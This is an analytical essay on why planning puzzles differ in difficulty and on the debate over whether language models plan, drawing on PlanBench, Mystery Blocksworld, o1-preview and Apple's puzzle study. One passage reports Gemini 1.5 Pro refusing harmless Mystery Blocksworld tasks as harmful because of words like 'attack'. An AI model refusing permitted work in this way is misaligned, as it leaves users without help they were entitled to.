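1. On odd-numbered moves, shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the pegs. The right direction depends on whether N is odd or even.
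2. On even-numbered moves, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with three disks moves disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, the order in which a binary counter switches on its bits. The player needs to keep track of the disks but doesn't need to search.

Blocksworld has far more states than the Tower of Hanoi and far shorter plans. There are n! ways to line up n blocks, and each line can be cut into k stacks at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. Because the order of the stacks on the table doesn't matter, the number of arrangements is the product of these two counts divided by k!. Summing over k gives 13 arrangements for three blocks, 73 for four and 501 for five. OEIS's *Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives 58,941,091 for ten and about 66 trillion for fifteen. Ten disks on three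 pegs have only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, but moving a tower of ten disks takes 1,023 moves. No Blocksworld instance with ten blocks needs more than 20, counting a lift and the placement that follows as one move.

Finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is harder than finding any valid plan. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to deadlocks. Suppose that red is on blue and yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have red on orange and yellow on blue. Red can't move to orange until yellow has left, and yellow can't move to blue until red has left. One of them has to go to the table first, which adds an extra move. With one deadlock, either block can go. With many overlapping deadlocks, moving one block to the table may resolve several at once, and choosing the smallest set of blocks to move there is NP-hard. Sussman's anomaly contains no deadlock, and a simple procedure solves it optimally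 by moving a block straight to its final place whenever it can.

Gupta and Nau also show that Blocksworld plans would be exponentially long in some cases if the blocks had different sizes, no block could be placed on a smaller one, and the table had limited space. Tower of Hanoi is an example, where the disks are the blocks and the table has room for three stacks.

Sokoban has no comparable rule. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving one box can open or block paths for the others, so a pattern that solves one map may not work on the next. A solver generally has to try different orders of pushes and consider where each leads.

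| | Tower of Hanoi, N disks | Blocksworld, m blocks | Rush Hour, n × n grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan length | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | at most 2m moves for some valid plan | can grow exponentially with n | can grow exponentially with the map |
| Legal moves in a state | 2 or 3 | up to m(m − 1) | up to two directions per vehicle | up to four directions for the player |
| Dead ends | none | none | none | many |
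| Finding any plan | fixed rule | fixed rule | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Finding a shortest plan | the same fixed rule | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For the two PSPACE-complete puzzles, the table lists the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists, or whether one exists within a given length.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) uses a similar comparison to criticise an experiment that ranked puzzles by their minimum number of moves. It gives Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1, which counts the moves left open by the solution rule rather than all legal moves. On this argument, a model's success at carrying out more than 100 Hanoi moves is consistent with its failure on a much shorter Blocksworld plan. The argument seems right about search, but it seems weaker for Blocksworld if any valid plan is accepted, because Blocksworld also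 has a simple solution rule.

### From the worst case to a random instance

A proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete shows that some levels are very hard, and that the hardest get harder without limit as the maps grow. It doesn't show how common hard levels are. Culberson remarks that the levels in the proof are not much like those in the popular games. Their boxes never move more than one or two squares from their final positions, and serve to restrict the player's route. A generator that places boxes at random is very unlikely to produce a level that simulates a Turing machine, as those in the proof do.

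Monti and colleagues used Sokoban maps that consist of a single corridor, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box between them. The player walks to the box and pushes it to the end, so the solution requires no search. These maps are useful for testing whether models can keep count over a long plan, and the reasoning models the researchers tested did worse when the solution needed more than 25 moves. The maps don't test whether models can handle what makes Sokoban PSPACE-complete.

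Blocksworld provides more evidence that typical instances can be much easier than the worst ones. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, yet Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program that finds one for random instances with up to about 150 blocks. Their methods can find a nearly shortest plan for ten thousand blocks in under a second.

Researchers have also studied tasks in which even the actions are random. Bylander wrote in 1994 that NP-complete problems seemed to be hard only within narrow ranges, but that little similar research had been done on PSPACE-complete problems. His analysis suggested that planning was similar, since simple methods could handle most random STRIPS instances under certain assumptions about their distribution.

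The difficulty of a generated task depends most on the number of actions relative to the number of facts. With very few actions, there is often a goal fact that no action can make true, and a program can quickly prove that no plan exists. With very many, some action nearly always brings the solver closer to the goal, so it can succeed without looking far ahead. The hard instances lie between these extremes, where some have plans, others don't, and it is hard to tell which. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen tested planners on instances from this middle region. A planner that translated the instances into logical formulas did better than two that relied on heuristic local search, even though heuristic search was then doing very well on the competition domains.

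Random actions don't represent things like trucks, elevators or towers, so it is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary domains. In *Generating SAS+ Planning Tasks of Specified Causal Structure*, Katz, Lee and Sohrabi write that the few existing ways of sampling random tasks severely limit the tasks' structure. Their method lets the user choose a causal graph, which shows which parts of a state must change or have particular values before other parts can change. In a delivery task, for example, the package's position depends on the truck's position, but not the other way round.

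### How a generator can aim for hard instances

In some domains, a single setting fixes the length of the plan. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, each extra disk roughly doubles it. Difficulty is harder to control with Blocksworld generators. In one that Hoffmann describes, the only parameter is the number of blocks, so two instances of the same size can contain different numbers of deadlocks, and one can be much harder to solve optimally than the other.

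A Sokoban generator can work backwards. It places all the boxes on their targets and then has the player pull them instead of pushing. If the player stands to the left of a box and pulls it one square to the left, the reverse of that move is a legal push to the right. The generator makes a series of these pulls and uses the final position as the start of the puzzle. Playing the moves in reverse solves the puzzle, so every instance has a solution and the generator doesn't need to run a solver to check.

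A long series of pulls doesn't guarantee a hard puzzle, because the player might pull a box six squares away and then bring it back by another route. A more careful generator records every position it can reach with one pull, then every new position it can reach with two, and so on. A position that first appears after 30 pulls needs at least 30 pushes to solve. Larger maps have too many positions to record, so the generator has to estimate hardness instead. Bento, Pereira and Lelis (2019), in *Procedural Generation of Initial States of Sokoban*, estimate it using pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as one with only a few of the boxes. Their system, Beta, also favours positions unlike those it has already reached, so that it doesn't stay in one part of the search.

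Rush Hour is small enough to search exhaustively. Since the player can undo every move, the positions fall into clusters in which each position can be reached from all the others. In *Solving Rush Hour, the Puzzle*, Fogleman (2018) set out to list one puzzle from each cluster, starting from the hardest position in that cluster. Fogleman also left out any puzzle whose solution would stay the same if a vehicle were removed. This avoids a weakness of many difficulty parameters, which count extra objects even if they don't affect the solution.

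### Estimating difficulty without solving the instance

A planner can often estimate the difficulty of a generated instance without solving it. The usual method is delete relaxation, the simplification that HSP and FF use, in which actions never make a fact false. In Blocksworld, the hand would still count as empty after picking up a block from the table, and the block would still count as on the table. This helps because, as Bylander showed, a program can find a plan in polynomial time if no action removes a fact and no precondition requires a fact to be false. Finding a shortest plan is still NP-hard, so planners use an approximation.

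A common one, called h_add, gives every fact a cost. Facts that are true at the start cost 0. Any other fact costs 1 plus the total cost of the preconditions of the action that produces it, and if several actions can produce it, h_add takes the cheapest. The estimate for the instance is the sum of the costs of its goal facts. In the instance with four coloured blocks, where the goal is to have orange on red, the costs are:

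| Fact | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| yellow clear; red clear; hand empty; orange on table | none needed | 0 each |
| orange clear | unstack yellow from orange | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| holding orange | pick up orange | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| orange on red | stack orange on red | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The estimate is three actions, but the shortest plan has four. The estimate leaves out putting yellow down, which is unnecessary if the hand always counts as empty.

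The error grows if the goal also requires yellow to be on orange. That fact is true at the start and, without deletions, stays true, so the estimate is still 3. The hand actually needs six actions to take yellow off, put it down, move orange onto red and put yellow back. The estimate can also be too high, because h_add counts shared work more than once. If two passengers are waiting on the same floor, it may count the same elevator trip once for each of them.

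In the binary counter these mistakes cancel out exactly. h_add assigns bit 1 a value of 1. Bit 2 requires bit 1 and gets a value of 2. Bit 3 requires both and gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the value doubles with every further bit. The sum for n bits is 2ⁿ − 1, the true length of the plan. h_add counts the lower bits repeatedly, which happens to make up for ignoring that the real counter keeps switching them off. FF's relaxed plan switches on each bit only once, so for 20 bits its estimate is 20 instead of more than a million.

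Debnath and colleagues found that h_add and the length of the shortest plan ranked small instances from three ordinary domains in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. But plan length is only one kind of difficulty, and delete relaxation can miss dead ends. Suppose a Sokoban player has pushed two boxes against a wall that has only one target along it. Neither box can leave the wall, so one will never reach a target. In the relaxed task, the target still counts as free after the first box arrives, so the second box can go there too. The h_add estimate for this unsolvable position may therefore be only a few moves.

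## The view that language models retrieve plans and do not search for them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. Kambhampati created *PlanBench* with Karthik Valmeekam and others. The group, which also includes Kaya Stechly, has used it to argue that the models piece together plans from their training data. Most of the group's planning tests used models released before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but later researchers have had to answer the argument.

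### Approximate retrieval

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) likens this to an n-gram model, an older kind of program that predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. By this comparison, GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, is roughly a 3001-gram model. Kambhampati calls this way of producing text approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record unchanged, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, so its answer may blend several texts and match none of them exactly.

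Approximate retrieval can easily look like planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish between knowledge of a domain and the ability to assemble a plan that works in it. They grant that language models contain much of this knowledge, including which actions exist and what plans usually look like. A request for a wedding plan tests little else, because nobody intends to execute the answer action by action. Blocksworld also tests the ability to assemble a plan, since putting one block in its place can bury another that still has to move. But a model may solve even a Blocksworld problem without assembling a plan if it can retrieve a closely matching case.

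They also argue that a language model "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", because it spends the same time on every token, however hard the question is. If asked for a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it answers equally fast every time, even though some of these questions take enormously longer to settle than others and no program can settle them all.

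This is a good argument when a model must answer at once and the task requires a lot of search. It is much weaker for Blocksworld with five blocks, where putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks takes very little computation per action. A large model does billions of arithmetic operations for each token, which should be enough. The argument is also weaker if the model writes out long reasoning first, because its total computation then grows with the length of that reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues reply in a footnote that step-by-step prompts and training change the nature of the original prompt or training. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the changed system can plan.

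### What PlanBench found

In the group's first results, reported in the early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), only about 3% of the plans from models of GPT-3's generation worked. The later version added GPT-4, which averaged about 12% across several domains.

Their main test set has 600 Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks, which need plans of 2 to 16 actions. Each prompt gave the rules in English, one solved instance and a new one to solve. GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. The researchers also gave 50 people one instance each. Of these, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, though the researchers hadn't asked for optimal plans.

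*PlanBench* has eight types of test, one of which comes in three variants. Valmeekam and colleagues report these Blocksworld scores for GPT-4 and for InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions:

| Test | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| Find an optimal plan | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| Judge a given plan and explain any fault | 58.6% | 12.0% |
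| Predict the state after given actions | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replan after a surprise | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Extend a repeating pattern from an example plan | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Reuse the first part of an example plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Same task as the example, goal facts reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Same task, goal stated less fully | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Same task, goal stated more fully | 58.0% | 60.5% |

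InstructGPT-3's scores fit the retrieval view very well. The model succeeded 77.8% of the time when only the order of the goal facts changed and it could copy the plan from the example, but 6.8% of the time when it needed a new plan. The later version of the 2023 study also reports that InstructGPT-3 failed many problems it had previously solved when the researchers replaced the example in the prompt, a change that shouldn't affect a solver working from the rules.

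GPT-4 depended less on copying, but many of its failures were basic. The researchers regraded its plans, ignoring every precondition and every fact that an action removes. Under this standard, a plan to put the orange block on the red one would pass if "stack orange on red" appeared anywhere in it. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed, so they must have left out an action that directly produces a goal fact.

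The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on most of a separate set of 1,000 solved Blocksworld instances. It then solved 122 of the 600 test instances, up from 6. They describe the effect as limited, but the gain is large, and anyone who holds their view would expect a large gain from training on similar tasks.

### New names for the same blocks

Mystery Blocksworld is the obfuscated version in which one block "craves" another, and Randomized Mystery Blocksworld uses meaningless strings instead of English words. The rule for lifting a block off the table looks roughly like this in each version (the strings in the last row are invented for illustration):

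| Version | Action | Facts required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | pick up a | a is clear; a is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Mystery | attack a | province a; planet a; harmony |
| Randomized | q7xv a | m2kd a; z9tr a; w4bn |

Scores collapsed under both sets of names. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 600:

| Model and prompt | Plain | Mystery | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
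| GPT-3.5, one example | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no example | 376 | 5 | – |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored best on plain Blocksworld among the ordinary language models the group tested up to September 2024, but its lead almost disappeared on Mystery Blocksworld. For most of the Mystery instances, GPT-3.5 replied that no solution existed and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer, saying that an answer would be harmful, perhaps because the prompt repeatedly used words such as "attack" and "pain".

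Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the earlier successes more likely came from pattern matching than from reasoning, since reasoning should still work when the names change. They later gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld. Language models translate well, so GPT-4 could in principle have translated each problem, solved it and translated the plan back, but it solved only 10% of the problems.

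### Teaching a method by example

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model worked examples that include the intermediate steps, in the hope that it learns the method and not just the form of the answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on an especially easy kind of Blocksworld problem, where all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order, which takes 2(n − 1) actions for n blocks. Their 261 instances had stacks of 3 to 20 blocks, while the worked examples for this kind of task had stacks of only 2 or 3.

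They wrote prompts of different generality. The broadest just told the model to think step by step. Another, the "progression proof", annotated each action in an example with the state before it, the reason it was legal and the state after it, which would work in any PDDL domain. A Blocksworld prompt demonstrated the rule of unstacking everything and rebuilding. The stacking prompt covered only the task of building one stack from the table. These were the results:

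| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld rule | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked examples help only when they are very specific to the problem, but they overstate how clearly their figures support this. The general rule helped GPT-4 nearly as much as the narrow one did, and it helped Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus considerably more.

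The finding about size is stronger. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though a taller stack only needs more repetitions of the same two actions. This shows that the models had not learned the method perfectly, but a model that had learned it and made occasional mistakes would also have done worse on taller stacks.

Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated error with a separate arithmetic test. Five language models each answered all 118 sums that combine two one-digit numbers into another one-digit number, and made no mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the five, still did badly at simplifying long expressions built entirely from such sums. The researchers infer that the models had failed to learn the procedure. This doesn't quite follow, because simplifying a long expression also involves finding the next sum, copying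 the rest correctly and keeping track of the brackets, and a model that answers every one-digit sum correctly can still make errors in these other steps.

One exception was a task in which GPT-4 Turbo read a list of people who did or did not flip a coin and had to say whether it was still heads up. Its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 steps. Stechly and colleagues note that the task requires little more than counting. Even so, the result shows that examples could sometimes teach a model a procedure that it kept applying well beyond the lengths at which its accuracy was perfect.

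### o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early large reasoning model (LRM), in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had tested it on *PlanBench* in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The model solved 587 of the 600 plain Blocksworld instances (97.8%) with no example in the prompt.

o1-preview scored 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld with no example in the prompt and 41.6% with one. An example therefore seems to have hurt o1-preview, though it had helped GPT-4 on the same instances. Both scores appear in the same results table and again in the group's longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). The count printed beside the lower score is 247 of 600, which is 41.2%, so either the count or the percentage must be wrong.

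The words of Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time and could have entered o1-preview's training data. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore replaced them with new random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the instances. In Logistics, its score fell from 94% with ordinary names to 52% with random ones. These are large drops, but every earlier model had scored close to zero with new names.

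o1-preview struggled with larger instances. The researchers tested it on 110 instances that had 6 to 20 blocks, kept the ordinary names and needed 20 to 40 actions. It solved only 23.6% of them, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. A solver that reliably applied the rule of unstacking and rebuilding would have solved them all. However, o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have lowered its score.

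They also took 100 small instances and made each one impossible by adding a fact to its goal. o1-preview recognised 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full but useless plan for the other 54. With random names, it recognised only 16 and also declared 11.5% of the solvable instances impossible. Earlier models almost never called an instance unsolvable in this test.

o1-preview solved 12.7% of 55 small Sokoban instances with one to four boxes, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none. A separate evaluation, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), found o1-preview more promising in Grippers, a simple domain in which robots carry objects, than in Termes, a more spatial domain in which robots build towers. The paper attributes this difference to the actions in Termes being less directly tied to the wording of the task.

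OpenAI charged about $42 per 100 instances for o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on plain instances and 111 seconds on randomized ones. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every instance, taking about a quarter of a second per instance whether or not the names were randomized. It ran on a personal computer at almost no cost.

### A model that proposes and a checker that rejects

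Kambhampati and colleagues do see a use for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a model proposes a plan and one or more "critics" check it. For a PDDL task, the critic can be VAL, the standard plan validator. If the plan fails, the model receives feedback in a new prompt, which can be as vague as "try again" or can list every error. The loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

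No invalid plan can get through, provided that the checker and its description of the domain are correct. But the system can only find a solution if the model eventually proposes one. The measured gains were large in some domains and small in others:

| Model and instances | Model alone | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
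| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| o1-preview, larger Blocksworld | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| o1-preview, Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| o1-mini, larger Blocksworld | 0.9% | 10.0% |

GPT-4 starts at zero because the researchers chose instances it had already failed. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the resulting 82% in their 2024 paper on LLM-Modulo as though it were the success rate for all of Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 34% of plain Blocksworld instances unaided, so if the 50 chosen instances were typical of its failures, its overall success rate with feedback would be closer to 88%. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds of feedback, and its successes in Blocksworld took 3.7 rounds on average.

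Extra guesses can't fully explain o1-preview's gain on the larger Blocksworld instances. Eight independent attempts, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve at most about 88% of the instances, and fewer if some instances were harder than others. The loop reached 98.2% within seven rounds, so o1-preview evidently made some use of the feedback. In Sokoban, repeated guessing could have produced the whole gain.

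GPT-4's rough plans also reduced the search needed by LPG, a classical planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plan was no better than an empty one, which is consistent with its plans being useful only when the words are familiar.

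Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears if the checker is replaced with a second language model that also retrieves its verdicts. They tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle about giving different colours to connected points, and found that it did worse when it checked its own answers. It sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it as correct and moved on to a wrong one.

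### What the group has said since

In February 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that language models could not plan by themselves and that the choice of model made little difference. Seven months later o1-preview solved nearly all of their main test set without a checker. In response, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that earlier models were approximate retrievers, whereas o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", a fundamentally different kind of model. They guessed that it might run some kind of search over possible lines of reasoning before answering.

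In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning models in less exotic terms than before, as language models with an extra stage of training. In this stage, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful outputs more likely. They see this as LLM-Modulo moved into training, with the checker's verdicts compiled into the model.

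Training on a checker's verdicts is a reasonable explanation for the new ability, and it fits the poor results of models without such training. But it doesn't make the February 2024 claim right, because a model trained this way still writes its plan one token at a time, with no checker present when it answers. Later models improved further, and Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored the best of three classical planners on new instances from competition domains.

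Kambhampati and colleagues now put more weight on two other claims. The first, which is a separate dispute, is that people should not read a reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The second is that people should base their trust in a plan on checking the plan itself. Better scores don't refute the second claim, because even if 98% of a model's plans are correct, users can't tell which 2% are wrong without checking them.

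### Does failure under new names show retrieval?

The argument from renaming assumes that a solver working from the stated rules would ignore the names. GPT-4 did not ignore them, so the argument concludes that it was retrieving plans. The assumption is true of a classical planner, but less clearly true of a solver that works entirely in words and may handle some words less well than others. The group's study could have tested whether renaming also affects people, but its 50 human participants saw only plain Blocksworld.

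Small losses in accuracy per action can also cause a large drop in the success rate. Suppose that a plan has eight actions and that a model is equally likely to get each one right. A success rate of 97.8% then requires 99.7% accuracy per action, and a rate of 37.3% requires 88.4%. So o1-preview's drop under random names might reflect about one extra mistake in every nine actions. By the same calculation, GPT-4's drop from 35% to 0.17% on Mystery Blocksworld, with no example in the prompt, would mean a fall from about 88% to 45% per action, which is hard to explain as mere difficulty with unfamiliar words.

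GPT-4 clearly relied on familiar words. It may have recalled whole plans, or it may have learned a general routine for blocks, such as clearing the stack and rebuilding, that only words like "block" and "unstack" trigger. Changing the names can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing new arrangements of blocks could, because a routine should work on them and recalled plans should fail.

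The result with the dictionary is hard to explain on a simple version of the retrieval view. If GPT-4 could translate the task and retrieve a plan for ordinary Blocksworld, it should have scored about 35% on Mystery Blocksworld, not 10%. It seems to have had trouble chaining operations together, whether or not any of them was retrieval. In another test, the researchers had GPT-4 write out the state before and after each action. This raised the number of instances it solved only from 206 to 214 on ordinary Blocksworld, but from 26 to 54 on Mystery Blocksworld. The researchers dismiss the gain as insignificant, and 9% is a poor score, but writing down the state should help a model that loses track of what it is doing and not one that merely recalls plans.

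## The view that long tasks fail in execution and not in planning

A model that loses track of what it is doing can fail a long task even if it had the right plan from the start. Some researchers think this explains many of the failures that critics blame on poor planning. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Occasional mistakes in execution are much more likely to make a model fail a 500-step task than a 5-step one.

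### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that no step affects any other, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes two steps with probability p × p, and L steps with probability p^L. To find the length at which half of all runs succeed, set p^L = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives L × ln p = ln 0.5, so:

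L = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.99, L is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is about 693. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which 80% of runs succeed.

| Accuracy per step | Length at which 80% succeed | Length at which 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

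When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore hide progress. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a one-step test, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long.

The formula gives the same success rate whether the errors are bad choices or careless slips. A Sokoban player who chooses the wrong push once in every hundred moves fails as often as one who always chooses well but writes down the wrong direction once in every hundred. Poor planning could therefore produce the same exponential fall in success as poor execution, so the fall alone is not evidence for the execution view.

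Real steps are rarely independent, either. Suppose that half of a model's runs are flawless and that it makes mistakes on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate at the start is 1%, as in the second row of the table, but it completes 69 steps in 62% of runs instead of 50%, and 693 steps in 50% of runs instead of 0.1%. Researchers who fit this curve to AI agents' success on increasingly long jobs face the same problem. Accuracy can also change during a task, for example if the growing text confuses the model. And a model can recover from some mistakes, such as a bad move in Blocksworld that it notices and undoes.

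### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published a study that brought this question to a much wider public. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which they have since revised, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Transfer a stack of n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
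| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | roughly proportional to n; 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in a new order, with room for only one other stack | roughly proportional to n |

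The main comparison set Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long reasoning trace against the same model without one, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, against its ordinary model, V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, however long.

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a size that varied by model and puzzle, both kinds of model failed almost every time. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with 5 disks (31 moves) and almost never with 8 (255 moves).

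Shojaee and colleagues also found that the reasoning models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The traces then became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The researchers took it as a sign of a basic limit on how models can use extra reasoning.

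In another test, they put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt. This should have helped a great deal if the models' problem had been finding a method, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They call this a limitation in following logical steps. For the Tower of Hanoi, the result fits the execution view well, because the models either already knew the method or had just read it and still couldn't carry it out.

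The same test is much less informative for Checker Jumping. The algorithm in that prompt tries every legal move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the test doesn't separate execution from planning there.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results either. If Claude solved 95% of its attempts with 5 disks, the same error rate would have let it solve about 66% with 8 disks, but it solved almost none. With 8 disks, its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures). With 10 disks it sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, and with 12 it failed before move 50. Something about the larger puzzles evidently made each move harder, or made the model less reliable, well before the list of moves became long.

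The execution view has more trouble explaining the River Crossing results. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong by about the fourth. Claude can make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so slowly accumulating slips don't explain a failure at move 4. Shojaee and colleagues reproduce a reasoning trace from a puzzle with only two pairs, where Claude saw a broken rule when there was none, so it may not have properly understood the rules.

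Results from Blocks World support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks, which takes only seven moves. Under the simple formula, that is about one error in every nine moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks, or about one error in every 150 moves. Writing down a move is about equally difficult in both puzzles. But the Tower of Hanoi has a fixed rule for the next move, while this version of Blocks World requires some thought about where to put each block, because there isn't enough space to spread them all out on the table.

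### Output limits, impossible puzzles and a joke

Critics responded quickly to the study. The most widely shared response was a comment by Alex Lawsen, written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Its best-known argument is that the models' performance collapsed because they ran out of tokens. In the first version, the estimate that 64,000 tokens would allow only 6 or 7 disks was based on the assumption that a model would write out the whole list of moves again after every step. Readers pointed out that the models wrote the full list only once.

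The corrected version of Lawsen's comment estimates 10 tokens per move, which leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the collapse came at far fewer disks. It now suggests that the models chose to stop early. The evidence is a replication on Twitter, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Stopping early may explain some failed attempts, but it can't explain most of what Shojaee and colleagues report. A model that stops early leaves a correct list unfinished, whereas these models typically made an illegal move long before the end. The answer for 8 disks isn't very long either. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) put it at about 3,060 tokens in *BeyondBench*, a set of generated reasoning tests that leaves out any instance whose solution would not fit within a model's output limit. Shojaee and colleagues'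 revised paper no longer includes towers of more than 12 disks.

This view makes the shorter reasoning traces easier to explain. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reproduced some of the results and criticised the study in a post titled *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes Chan's view that models write less because they recognise their limits and look for alternatives to thousands of error-prone steps. A person who has to copy out a thousand moves might also skip the careful working. If the models did the same, that could explain both the shorter traces and the early mistakes.

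The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The first version of the paper gave the boat's capacity as three and reported failures for six or more pairs, but the puzzle has no solution at those sizes with a boat for three. A commenter on Chan's post noticed that the appendix could mean larger groups had a larger boat, and Chan accepted that this was possible. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised paper. They write that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, but it isn't clear from their reply which boat the original attempts used. They add that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, which is a fair defence of their main result.

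Lawsen also noticed that the researchers asked for the shortest solution in Blocks World, although their simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed this instruction would have attempted a harder task than the one they scored. In the revised paper, they ask only for a sequence of moves.

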